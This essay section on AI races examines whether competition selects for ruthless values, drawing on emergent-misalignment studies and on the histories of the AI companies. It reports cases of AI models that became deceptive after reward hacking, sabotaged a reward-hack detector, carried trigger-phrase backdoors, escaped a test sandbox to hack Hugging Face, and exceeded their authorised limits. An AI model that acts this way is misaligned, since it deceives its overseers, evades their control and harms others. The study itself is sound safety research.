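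### Contenders that cannot copy the winning strategy

Christiano lists ways his assumption might fail. The most basic is that people may not manage to align AI at all. Unaligned AI would then be better at thinking, an advantage that nobody could copy. Another is that some threats work in only one direction. An AI could threaten to kill people, but because it is less fragile than they are, they might have no equivalent threat to make.

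People may also be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. They could ask their own AI to copy it, but an AI that checks each step against their wishes can't carry out a plan whose purpose they can't see. If it stops checking, they have to trust its idea of their long-term interests.

Competition does select for one feature of terminal values, which is how much an agent cares about the distant future. Suppose that resources grow by 3 per cent a year and that twice the resources do twice the good. An agent that counts next year's good as worth 2 per cent less than this year's will keep waiting, while one that discounts by 4 per cent will spend now and fall behind. Patient agents need not be cruel, but patience is harder to combine with some kinds of kindness. An agent that wants the universe to contain many happy people can wait a thousand years, but one that wants to look after the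 people alive today has to act before they die.

Other values rule out winning moves. An agent that thinks lying is wrong in itself can't copy a strategy that depends on lies. A contender's scruples, the things it refuses to do whatever the benefit, are separate from its aims. If the reply is right, kind aims can survive the competition, but only when their holders give up any scruples that rule out winning moves.

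Selection can affect values and behaviour differently. Suppose that 70 per cent of contenders have kind aims and 30 per cent have selfish ones, and that 60 per cent of the kind contenders have scruples but only 20 per cent of the selfish ones do. Suppose also that contenders without scruples survive each round 1.3 times as often as those with them, and that aims have no separate effect on who wins.

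| | At the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contenders with kind aims | 70% | 61% | 56% |
| Contenders without scruples | 52% | 80% | 94% |

Kind aims become less common only because they tend to go with scruples. However long the contest lasts, their share never drops below 54 per cent, which is their share among contenders without scruples. Scruples nearly vanish, and the most likely winner after ten rounds has kind aims and will harm others to achieve them. Whether this confirms premise 3 depends on which of the winner's values one cares about. If the winner will keep using harm as a means after the race, its kind aims may be little comfort to the people it harms. But if it accepted harm only as necessary for winning, it has no reason to continue once it has won.

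Finally, some values put an AI that holds them at a disadvantage while the contest lasts, as in Carlsmith's example of frail humans who need protection. The strength of selection against these values depends on how many resources they take. If keeping humans alive takes a millionth of an AI's resources, and this makes the AI's growth in each round smaller by a millionth, it would take about 700,000 rounds to halve the odds in favour of such AIs. Selection would then have almost no effect on a small amount of kindness. Protecting humans could take far more resources in an all-out race, for instance if the waste heat from industry made the Earth uninhabitable without huge shelters. An AI that cared about humans only slightly would then not build them.

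### The cost of checking successors

The reply assumes that an agent can wait without changing. But the agent has to pass its power on to later versions of itself, copies, heirs or machines it designs, and it must make sure that they share its values. An agent that only needs its successors to hold power, whatever they value, can skip these checks, so it can try new designs sooner and copy itself more freely. Competition might therefore favour indifferent agents even if all the contenders were patient and equally clever.

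Small differences in growth compound over many generations. Suppose that two AI developers start with equal strength. Each new generation of systems makes the first developer 20 per cent stronger. The second spends a tenth of its effort on checking that each generation shares its aims, so it gains only 18 per cent. After 12 generations the second developer still has 45 per cent of their combined strength, but after 50 it has 30 per cent, and after 200 about 3 per cent. Checking would therefore be only a slight disadvantage in a short race, but it might be a severe one in a long race between machines that design their own successors.

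Colonial history is a loose parallel. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, but some of those colonies became very influential, and so did the founding countries' culture. Today's most powerful societies are not the ones that work hardest to control what their members think.

One consideration that weakens the argument as support for premise 3 is that the need to check successors burdens anyone with definite aims, good or bad. A dictator who wants his family to rule forever has as much reason to test his machines as a democracy does. So does a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with one kind of object, and it would have to insist that its successors have exactly the same goal. Selection here favours those who care less about whether their successors share their aims. The values that come out of such a contest may be strange, but there's no particular reason to expect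 them to be cruel. An exception would be an aim that is easy to check. "Make more copies of this program" may be easier to verify in a successor than "help people to flourish", which would give the first an advantage.

Second, it may become easier to check a successor's goals. Software can copy itself exactly, and a machine whose goal sat in a separate component could keep that component fixed while improving everything else. Present AI systems have no such component, so copying code labelled "goal" would not guarantee that the successor pursued it. But if an agent is careless about its successors, they may turn against it, and it would then lose power as well as control.

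Selection probably favours agents that tolerate some change in their successors, but not too much, because agents that demand perfect resemblance fall behind and those whose successors don't resemble them leave no lasting lineage. Values could therefore drift during a long contest. Lock-in would also be harder, because the winning lineage would have tolerated change, though it might become stricter once it has no rivals.

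### If every contender behaves alike

Polborn's proof that behaviour converges is the extreme case of this reply, since a contest can't select among the values of contenders who all act alike. Converged behaviour can still change the people involved. A leader who plans to be ruthless for ten years and then generous must still remember by then why generosity seemed worth the wait. People whose bold moves succeed tend to make more of them, including moves that endanger what they originally wanted. Someone who first wanted victory as a means may come to think that nothing else matters. This isn't selection, since no contender has lost a round because of its values, but the victor may be just as ruthless as if selection had occurred.

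This possibility weakens the reply more than the technical exceptions do, because it applies to ordinary human contenders in a short race. It is also hard to measure in people, since those who enter a race differ from those who stay out and nobody can rerun a career without the competition. Researchers can come close to such a rerun with AI systems by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one is rewarded for a particular kind of bad behaviour, and seeing what else changes.

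### When training for one behaviour changes others

In *Emergent Misalignment*, first released in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

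On a selected set of these questions, the model gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none on the same questions. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the model's rate was only about 6 per cent.

One control experiment matters more here than the headline figure. Another copy of the model was trained on the same insecure code, but with the user explaining that it was for a computer security class. This copy did not become misaligned. The behaviour was the same, but the explanation changed what it implied about the assistant's intentions. In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Its misaligned answers also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing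 wrong.

In a race, a developer is more likely to reward a bad shortcut by accident than to train a model on bad examples deliberately. Anthropic studied the accidental case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a test program exit and report success before running any tests. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where the tricks would work.

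The model learned to cheat, as intended. At about the same time, it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to cheating. It cooperated with imaginary criminals, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to have good aims. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved this kind of deceptive reasoning. When they asked it to work on the research project's own code, including building a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

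After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations like those used in the training but still misbehaved in some longer tasks that it carried out by itself. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in over 99 per cent of cases, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the security class, the wider misalignment depended on whether the model was learning to do something forbidden.

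Later experiments found the effect with milder material. *School of Reward Hacks*, also from 2025, reported that training GPT-4.1 on harmless examples of gaming a scoring rule made it talk about ruling as a dictator and try to avoid being shut down. OpenAI researchers found in the same year that further training on a few hundred benign examples largely restored a model's good conduct, which suggests that the change can be shallow.

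These experiments weaken the claim that competition affects only behaviour. An agent in Shulman's story acts like a Locust while its private aims stay the same. A language model has no separate place to keep its aims while training changes the rest of it, so training it towards one behaviour can also change its general character. A developer that rushed and left loopholes in its training might therefore build a worse system than it meant to, even if neither it nor its customers wanted a ruthless one.

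It is less clear how far this supports premise 3. Most of the answers in these studies were not misaligned, and Anthropic's researchers chose conditions in which they expected cheating. The results are about behaviour in tests, which is weaker evidence about terminal values. The framing results also suggest that a careful contender could avoid the problem, though they may encourage a less careful one too. A model that learns to harm an enemy because its makers say this is legitimate may stay polite and helpful to everyone else, which would benefit its makers but not the enemy.

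### Natural selection or breeding

Hendrycks bases his argument that natural selection will favour selfish AIs on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal success. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or not letting them reproduce.

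Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, such as wild animals, small random changes accumulate down separate family lines without anyone choosing among them. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large changes on purpose, companies take ideas from one another, and people decide which systems to release. The most important question is who controls reproduction, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself that then competed. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI is currently domesticated, and that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

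A domesticated AI need not be safe, as they acknowledge. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army that keeps improving its most lethal systems is breeding them in the same sense. Their argument therefore doesn't remove the problem in a race for world power, because the contenders are the breeders and what the AIs are like depends on what they select for. Companies competing for ordinary customers have reason to breed helpful, cautious systems, and Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, reports the view that commercial competition has driven a race towards better alignment. States that expected to lose a war might breed for other traits.

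Breeding may also fail if the animals understand it. An AI that already had selfish aims and knew what its developers were testing for could hide those aims. Boudry and Friederich agree, but point out that this explanation starts from a selfish AI, so it can't show how selection makes AIs selfish. To be a case of natural selection, the deception would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. Someone worried about the winner's values would care little which process produced them. The reward-hacking experiment also suggests that a system can become deceptive within a single training run.

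The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take a gloomier view in a paper published in *PNAS* in April 2026. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, experiments with even very simple digital organisms reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception. In one such experiment, Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

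The two sides therefore agree on the main distinction but disagree about how close AI is to the second kind. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some techniques are getting closer to it. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an AI agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it and tests whether the new version does anything useful and interesting. The agents also improve their own ability to write code. Boudry replies that people still set the tests, mainly collections of programming problems, and so decide which agents have descendants.

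A second disagreement is about what breeders select for. People have bred cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait makes the organism harder to control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding AI for intelligence is different because intelligence would help it deceive people and escape. Boudry counters that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This example is not very reassuring, since a chess program has no use for deception outside the game, but a system that plans, writes code and uses the internet might.

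Müller and his co-authors also doubt that a single breeder will stay in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users may select for qualities that its developer tried to remove, such as the ability to evade filters or attack computer systems. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred plants and animals without any central plan. Each of them wanted something different, and similar variety among AI users makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. The comparison is weakest in a race for power, where the breeders share the goal of winning.

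In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders will increasingly have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, and models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They admit that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

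Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also managed for millennia without understanding genetics. His larger objection is that AIs don't have goals in the way animals do. An animal's drives persist in every situation and serve its own survival, whereas an AI's goals are narrow and depend on the task it has been given. When a language model seems to deceive someone, he thinks, it is imitating deceptive people in its training data, with no interest of its own at stake. If he is right, an AI has no terminal values for the race to select, so it can't be the victor in the sense that premise 3 requires, and the victor would instead be whoever gave it the task.

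A commenter on the essay cites OpenAI's models, which broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On this view, a system with enough skill and a goal that harm serves can do serious harm without malice or a wish to survive. Another commenter expects agents with coherent, lasting goals to arrive soon, because AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks. Neither point shows that selection has made AIs selfish, but the first fits the objection from the race quite well as far as premise 2 goes, since it describes ruthless behaviour that is advantageous whatever the system's values are.

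Boudry does think blind selection would be dangerous if AIs began to reproduce in the wild, and he expects that they will at some point. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Once AIs were reproducing in the wild, attempts to wipe them out would favour those best at evading control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects an arms race between wild AIs and the obedient AIs hunting them, with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

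How long this would take matters in a race to a singleton. In one essay, Boudry says a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to arise, and in the other, millions of rounds. At one generation a day, a thousand generations would take less than three years and a million about 2,700 years. Escaped AIs might therefore become selfish during a takeoff of a few years if the lower figure is right, but if the higher one is right, someone would almost certainly have won first. Both figures are guesses. AIs that redesign themselves could also change much faster than random mutation allows, though Boudry and Friederich would say that such planned changes are no longer blind.

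Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Szathmáry's institute goes further, saying that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". An authority able to guarantee that everywhere would have one of the main powers of a singleton. If several states tried to enforce this control separately, each would have to trust that the others were not secretly breeding something more dangerous.

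## AI companies founded for safety that joined the race

The leading AI companies offer a rough check on whether competition changes contenders' values or only their behaviour. Several of their founders feared a race to build very powerful AI, wrote about it before they had anything to sell, and then joined the race. Their emails, charters and safety policies let readers compare what they promised with what they did later.

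### Why a new contender seemed the answer

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI worried him more than any other danger this century. But DeepMind matters to this history mainly because other people feared it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 email in which Elon Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email is much weaker evidence of what DeepMind wanted than of what Musk feared.

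OpenAI began as an answer to Google. Many of its founders' messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* open with an email Sam Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and if it was going to happen anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google do it first. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, includes a longer version of the email, in which he proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI". The project would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers, and the technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit.

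Rivals' spending influenced OpenAI's budget before the company existed. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk said this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending and urged them to announce $1 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

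Founders who start a company because they distrust a particular rival begin with high enmity, which gives them a reason to hurry even if their motives are good.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering in the 2010s whether he should work on AI at all. He decided that the danger depended heavily on how people built AI, so a careful company could reduce it for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

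Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, had helped to start it as the safer alternative to Google. He left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product, so that sales would not distract it. It also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

### The quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship"

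OpenAI's founders soon came to fear one another. By OpenAI's account, work on an AI for the video game Dota convinced them in early 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing. In July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion, a ceiling about 75 times what the nonprofit raised from all its donors. The founders negotiated over a new structure that could raise the money, and the main issue was who would control it.

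In September, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (Futurism, *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*). Musk had worried that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever warned that the proposed structure could give Musk himself "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. He had told them he did not want that, but they thought his conduct in the talks showed otherwise. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they also questioned whether "political goals" lay behind Altman's wish to be chief executive.

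The email ended with the hope that frank talk would help the company resist "the very strong forces it'll experience". Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and that they could leave or continue as a nonprofit, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman told one of Musk's associates that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. Musk later left and founded another contender, xAI, in 2023.

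Both sides have used this record against each other. Musk alleges in his suit that OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft undermined its mission. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accuses him of having used its researchers to improve Tesla's self-driving software. Even so, less than two years after founding OpenAI partly to prevent rule by one person, its founders suspected one another of wanting that power.

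Altman became chief executive of OpenAI. The board dismissed him in 2023, but he returned within days. This was a round of selection inside the company, in which new directors replaced those who had dismissed him.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI warned in its 2018 Charter that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start assisting that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

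The clause amounts to a promise of low enmity towards a rival with good values. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and whether that rival is ahead. Two companies a few weeks apart could each expect to finish first, and then neither would have to stop. Not For Private Gain's letter quotes Altman's prediction that somebody would probably develop AGI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, the two-year window opens by about January 2027, but the clause would apply only if OpenAI conceded that another company was ahead.

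OpenAI meanwhile changed its structure to raise money. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective way to pursue the mission. It now planned a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in which the nonprofit would keep control and hold a large stake. Its stated reasons were that the mission required more capital and that the nonprofit would grow richer with the company. It also promised that the mission would guide decisions about safety. Later in 2025, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at more than $100 billion.

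According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the Charter survives the restructuring, including the promise to stop and assist, but the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI once the company had developed it.

In April 2026, OpenAI issued new principles that no longer mention stepping aside for another project. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes this as a complete reversal on competition. In the new text, OpenAI acknowledged that it had become a much larger force in the world. A rival could hardly rely on the earlier promise now, although omitting it is not the same as revoking it.

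### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its main promise, about its own conduct, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If its models outgrew those safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

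Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over two years, and wanted to reinforce what worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this version the policy's most significant update yet.

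The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reviews Anthropic's own assessment of its policy. According to the assessment, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards somewhat, OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted frameworks of their own, and laws in California and New York had taken up the idea. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous the models were, and governments had moved very slowly. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had sometimes changed the requirements when they became inconvenient. He thinks the company has now basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable.

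People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. One insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post replies that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

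If the insider is right, the pledge depended on rivals from the start. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic made the condition explicit in June 2026, when it offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. According to Fudan University's summary of the reasoning behind such conditional pauses, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially, and its safety aims would go unmet because the others would carry on.

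### What the companies gave up in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Sutskever signed, and commented that these tools had to exist before anyone needed them.

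The same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In his September essay, Amodei cited the attack and the growing use of AI to build its successors as his reasons for wanting a slower pace. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman promised to match this. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also backed the essay but expected companies to hold back new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds that Hassabis supported the proposal, President Trump rejected a slowdown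 and China's leader dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

The companies also made choices that cost them something:

- Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".
- OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", as it put it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.
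- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed.
- Anthropic delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model could use up half of a three-month lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks the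 year before.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

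Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The company had already disclosed the delay in October, in the documents for its stock market listing. That makes the delay more believable, because false statements to investors carry legal risk, but less impressive as a new sacrifice. Anthropic also released new Claude models in September and November. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's second essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

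It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. The pause came two months after its own agents had attacked another company, when continuing as before might have driven away customers or brought in regulators. It is similarly unclear how much a company gives up by not selling a model that ignores its limits, since few businesses would want to buy one. The Mythos delay is the strongest of the four examples because it was the longest and, by Amodei's account, came when Anthropic was ahead.

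### Left, changed or converged

Some people who feared an AI race now lead companies competing in it. One explanation is that cautious people left or never entered, so only those willing to race remain. Perhaps the same people stayed but their goals changed. Or their goals may be the same, and they behave like their rivals because competition forces them to, as in Polborn's model, where competitors' behaviour converges.

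Choices that require a company to give up an advantage help distinguish these explanations. If only racers remain, we would expect them not to give up a lead voluntarily, and we would expect the cautious people who left to be outside the race. If the companies have come to care more about winning than about safety, we would also expect them to resist limits that bind everyone equally. If their behaviour converged, we would expect them to drop promises that bind them alone but welcome limits that also bind their rivals.

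| Event | Cautious people left or stayed out | Values changed | Behaviour converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who left OpenAI founded rival companies | Poor fit | Fits either way | Fits |
| OpenAI's new principles omit the promise to step aside | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic asks for longer delays by law than it imposes on itself | Poor fit | Partial fit | Fits |
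| Both companies paused without an agreement | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits only if the cost was small |

The broken or weakened promises, which draw the most criticism, are therefore the least useful evidence. All three explanations lead us to expect them.

Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches presents the voluntary rule as close to empty, since Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt. A company whose behaviour had converged with its rivals' would act as Anthropic has, accepting a short delay alone and a much longer one if its rivals had to accept it too. OpenAI likewise argues for shared standards so that more cautious developers aren't at a disadvantage, and complains that it makes safety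 decisions without knowing what other companies do.

A ruthless company in the lead might ask for the same rules, because a limit on everyone can protect its lead and a reputation for caution can help it sell shares. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's first essay was marketing for the stock market listing. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch, which gives companies a commercial reason to want the race to slow. Calls for common rules are therefore better evidence about the companies' incentives than about their values.

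The companies' histories suggest that selection among people acted largely on their beliefs. Anyone who thought that the world could stop AI, or that building it was wrong even if others did, had little reason to found an AI company. Altman believed that stopping it was almost impossible, and Amodei still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. This filter does not require founders to be cruel or greedy. It resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the founders are the people most convinced that the race will go on without them, and their entry helps to make that true.

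People who leave a company often rejoin the race elsewhere, as Musk, Amodei and Sutskever did. Others drop out, such as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about the danger. Many worried people stay, as the 1,386 signatories show. But signing requires little sacrifice, and anyone who had already left in protest could not have signed as an employee.

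It is harder to know whether values changed. The best evidence of a change in one person concerns Altman, and it points towards more caution. In a November 2026 post proposing limits on superintelligence, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that this was "not a natural position for me". If Brockman and Sutskever judged Musk correctly, he wanted control all along, and this became visible only when there was something to control. That would support premise 3 more than a later change would, because it suggests that the contest attracts people who want control. But this is one judgement, made by two people who were negotiating against him.

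Under a strict reading of Polborn's model, no company can stay more careful than its least careful rival, so the pauses count against full convergence and suggest that competition leaves some room for caution. A company with a lead of a few months can use part of it for safety, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos, and a company whose rivals are also slowing down loses less by pausing. By the same reasoning, that room should disappear when a company is behind or thinks the last round has begun. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic or OpenAI behaves in that position.

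The record also casts some doubt on Premise 2. Alberto argues that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate progress at the frontier, and both began with unusually strong concerns about safety, which would be surprising if caution were a severe handicap. Amodei says that a reputation for responsibility helped Anthropic recruit, so caution may even have been an advantage at times. But both companies reached the front while loosening commitments that might have held them back.

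The companies' views on what winning should mean are also unsettled. In October 2026, Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. This would create a singleton by force, though Altman's describing the proposal to staff does not mean he endorsed it. The next month, OpenAI said it wanted many companies to succeed rather than a single winner.

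### Whether a careful company helps

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it leads a "race to the top", in which other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. He has also asked new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that almost every time a few have done so, those companies have become much more interested in the practice. This account fits OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety frameworks, which came after Anthropic's, and Altman's promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators.

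Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which induces others to race too. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that the effect doesn't depend on leading, though he thinks it is stronger for the leader, and he acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

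How an extra contender affects risk depends on the race model. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with µ = 1, maximum enmity and no knowledge of anyone's capability, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. To bring it back to 50 per cent, the newcomer would have to reduce every team's enmity from 1 to about 0.67. Sharing safety research might do that, but a company founded out of distrust of the existing ones could just as easily increase enmity.

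How much Anthropic added to the race also depends on what its staff would otherwise have done. If most of them would have built the same models at OpenAI or Google, then without Anthropic there would have been fewer companies but not much less effort. If many would have stayed out of the field, as Amodei once considered doing, Anthropic's entry probably sped up the race.

The founders' strongest argument is still the one Altman made in 2015, that someone else will build the technology anyway, and today that usually means China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models and methods to draw on. The article concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead, because its rivals would have less to copy.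 On these figures, American companies, including those founded for safety, have cut China's lag roughly in half by going first.

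## Whether a secure winner could revise its values

Premise 4 is that the victor keeps its ruthless values after winning. Anthropic and OpenAI loosened promises that would have held them back while their rivals carried on, but a company that had beaten every rival could keep such promises again without being overtaken. At most, it would grow somewhat more slowly.

A secure winner would also have little need to hurry. If civilisation lasts a million years, a century spent deciding its future would take 0.01 per cent of that time. However the winner had behaved during the race, it could look for its own mistakes, consult the people it defeated and hand back some of its power. But it would have to want to, and the two best-known proposals for what to do next would be demanding for a contender that had just won a race.

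### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted a "long reflection", which MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. He now treats it as one version of "viatopia", his name for any intermediate state that puts society on track for an excellent future without settling what that future is. His provisional list of useful conditions includes keeping many futures possible, organising debate so that better arguments win over time, and making the arrangement hard to overturn. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, he argued against locking in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors nobody can see yet.

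Stocker explains in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that Ord places the long reflection after a period of constant danger that began in 1945, and that MacAskill expects it to start only when the risk of extinction is close to zero. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), who opposes the idea, cites proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

A contender that had just won a race might not be safe enough to begin reconsidering its values. If it had cut corners on the AI that brought it victory, that system could be the greatest remaining danger. Once safe, the winner would have to hold back from irreversible projects, such as settling space, and stop everyone else from starting them, possibly for longer than any state has lasted. It would also have to let the debate over its values reach any conclusion, including that it should give up its power.

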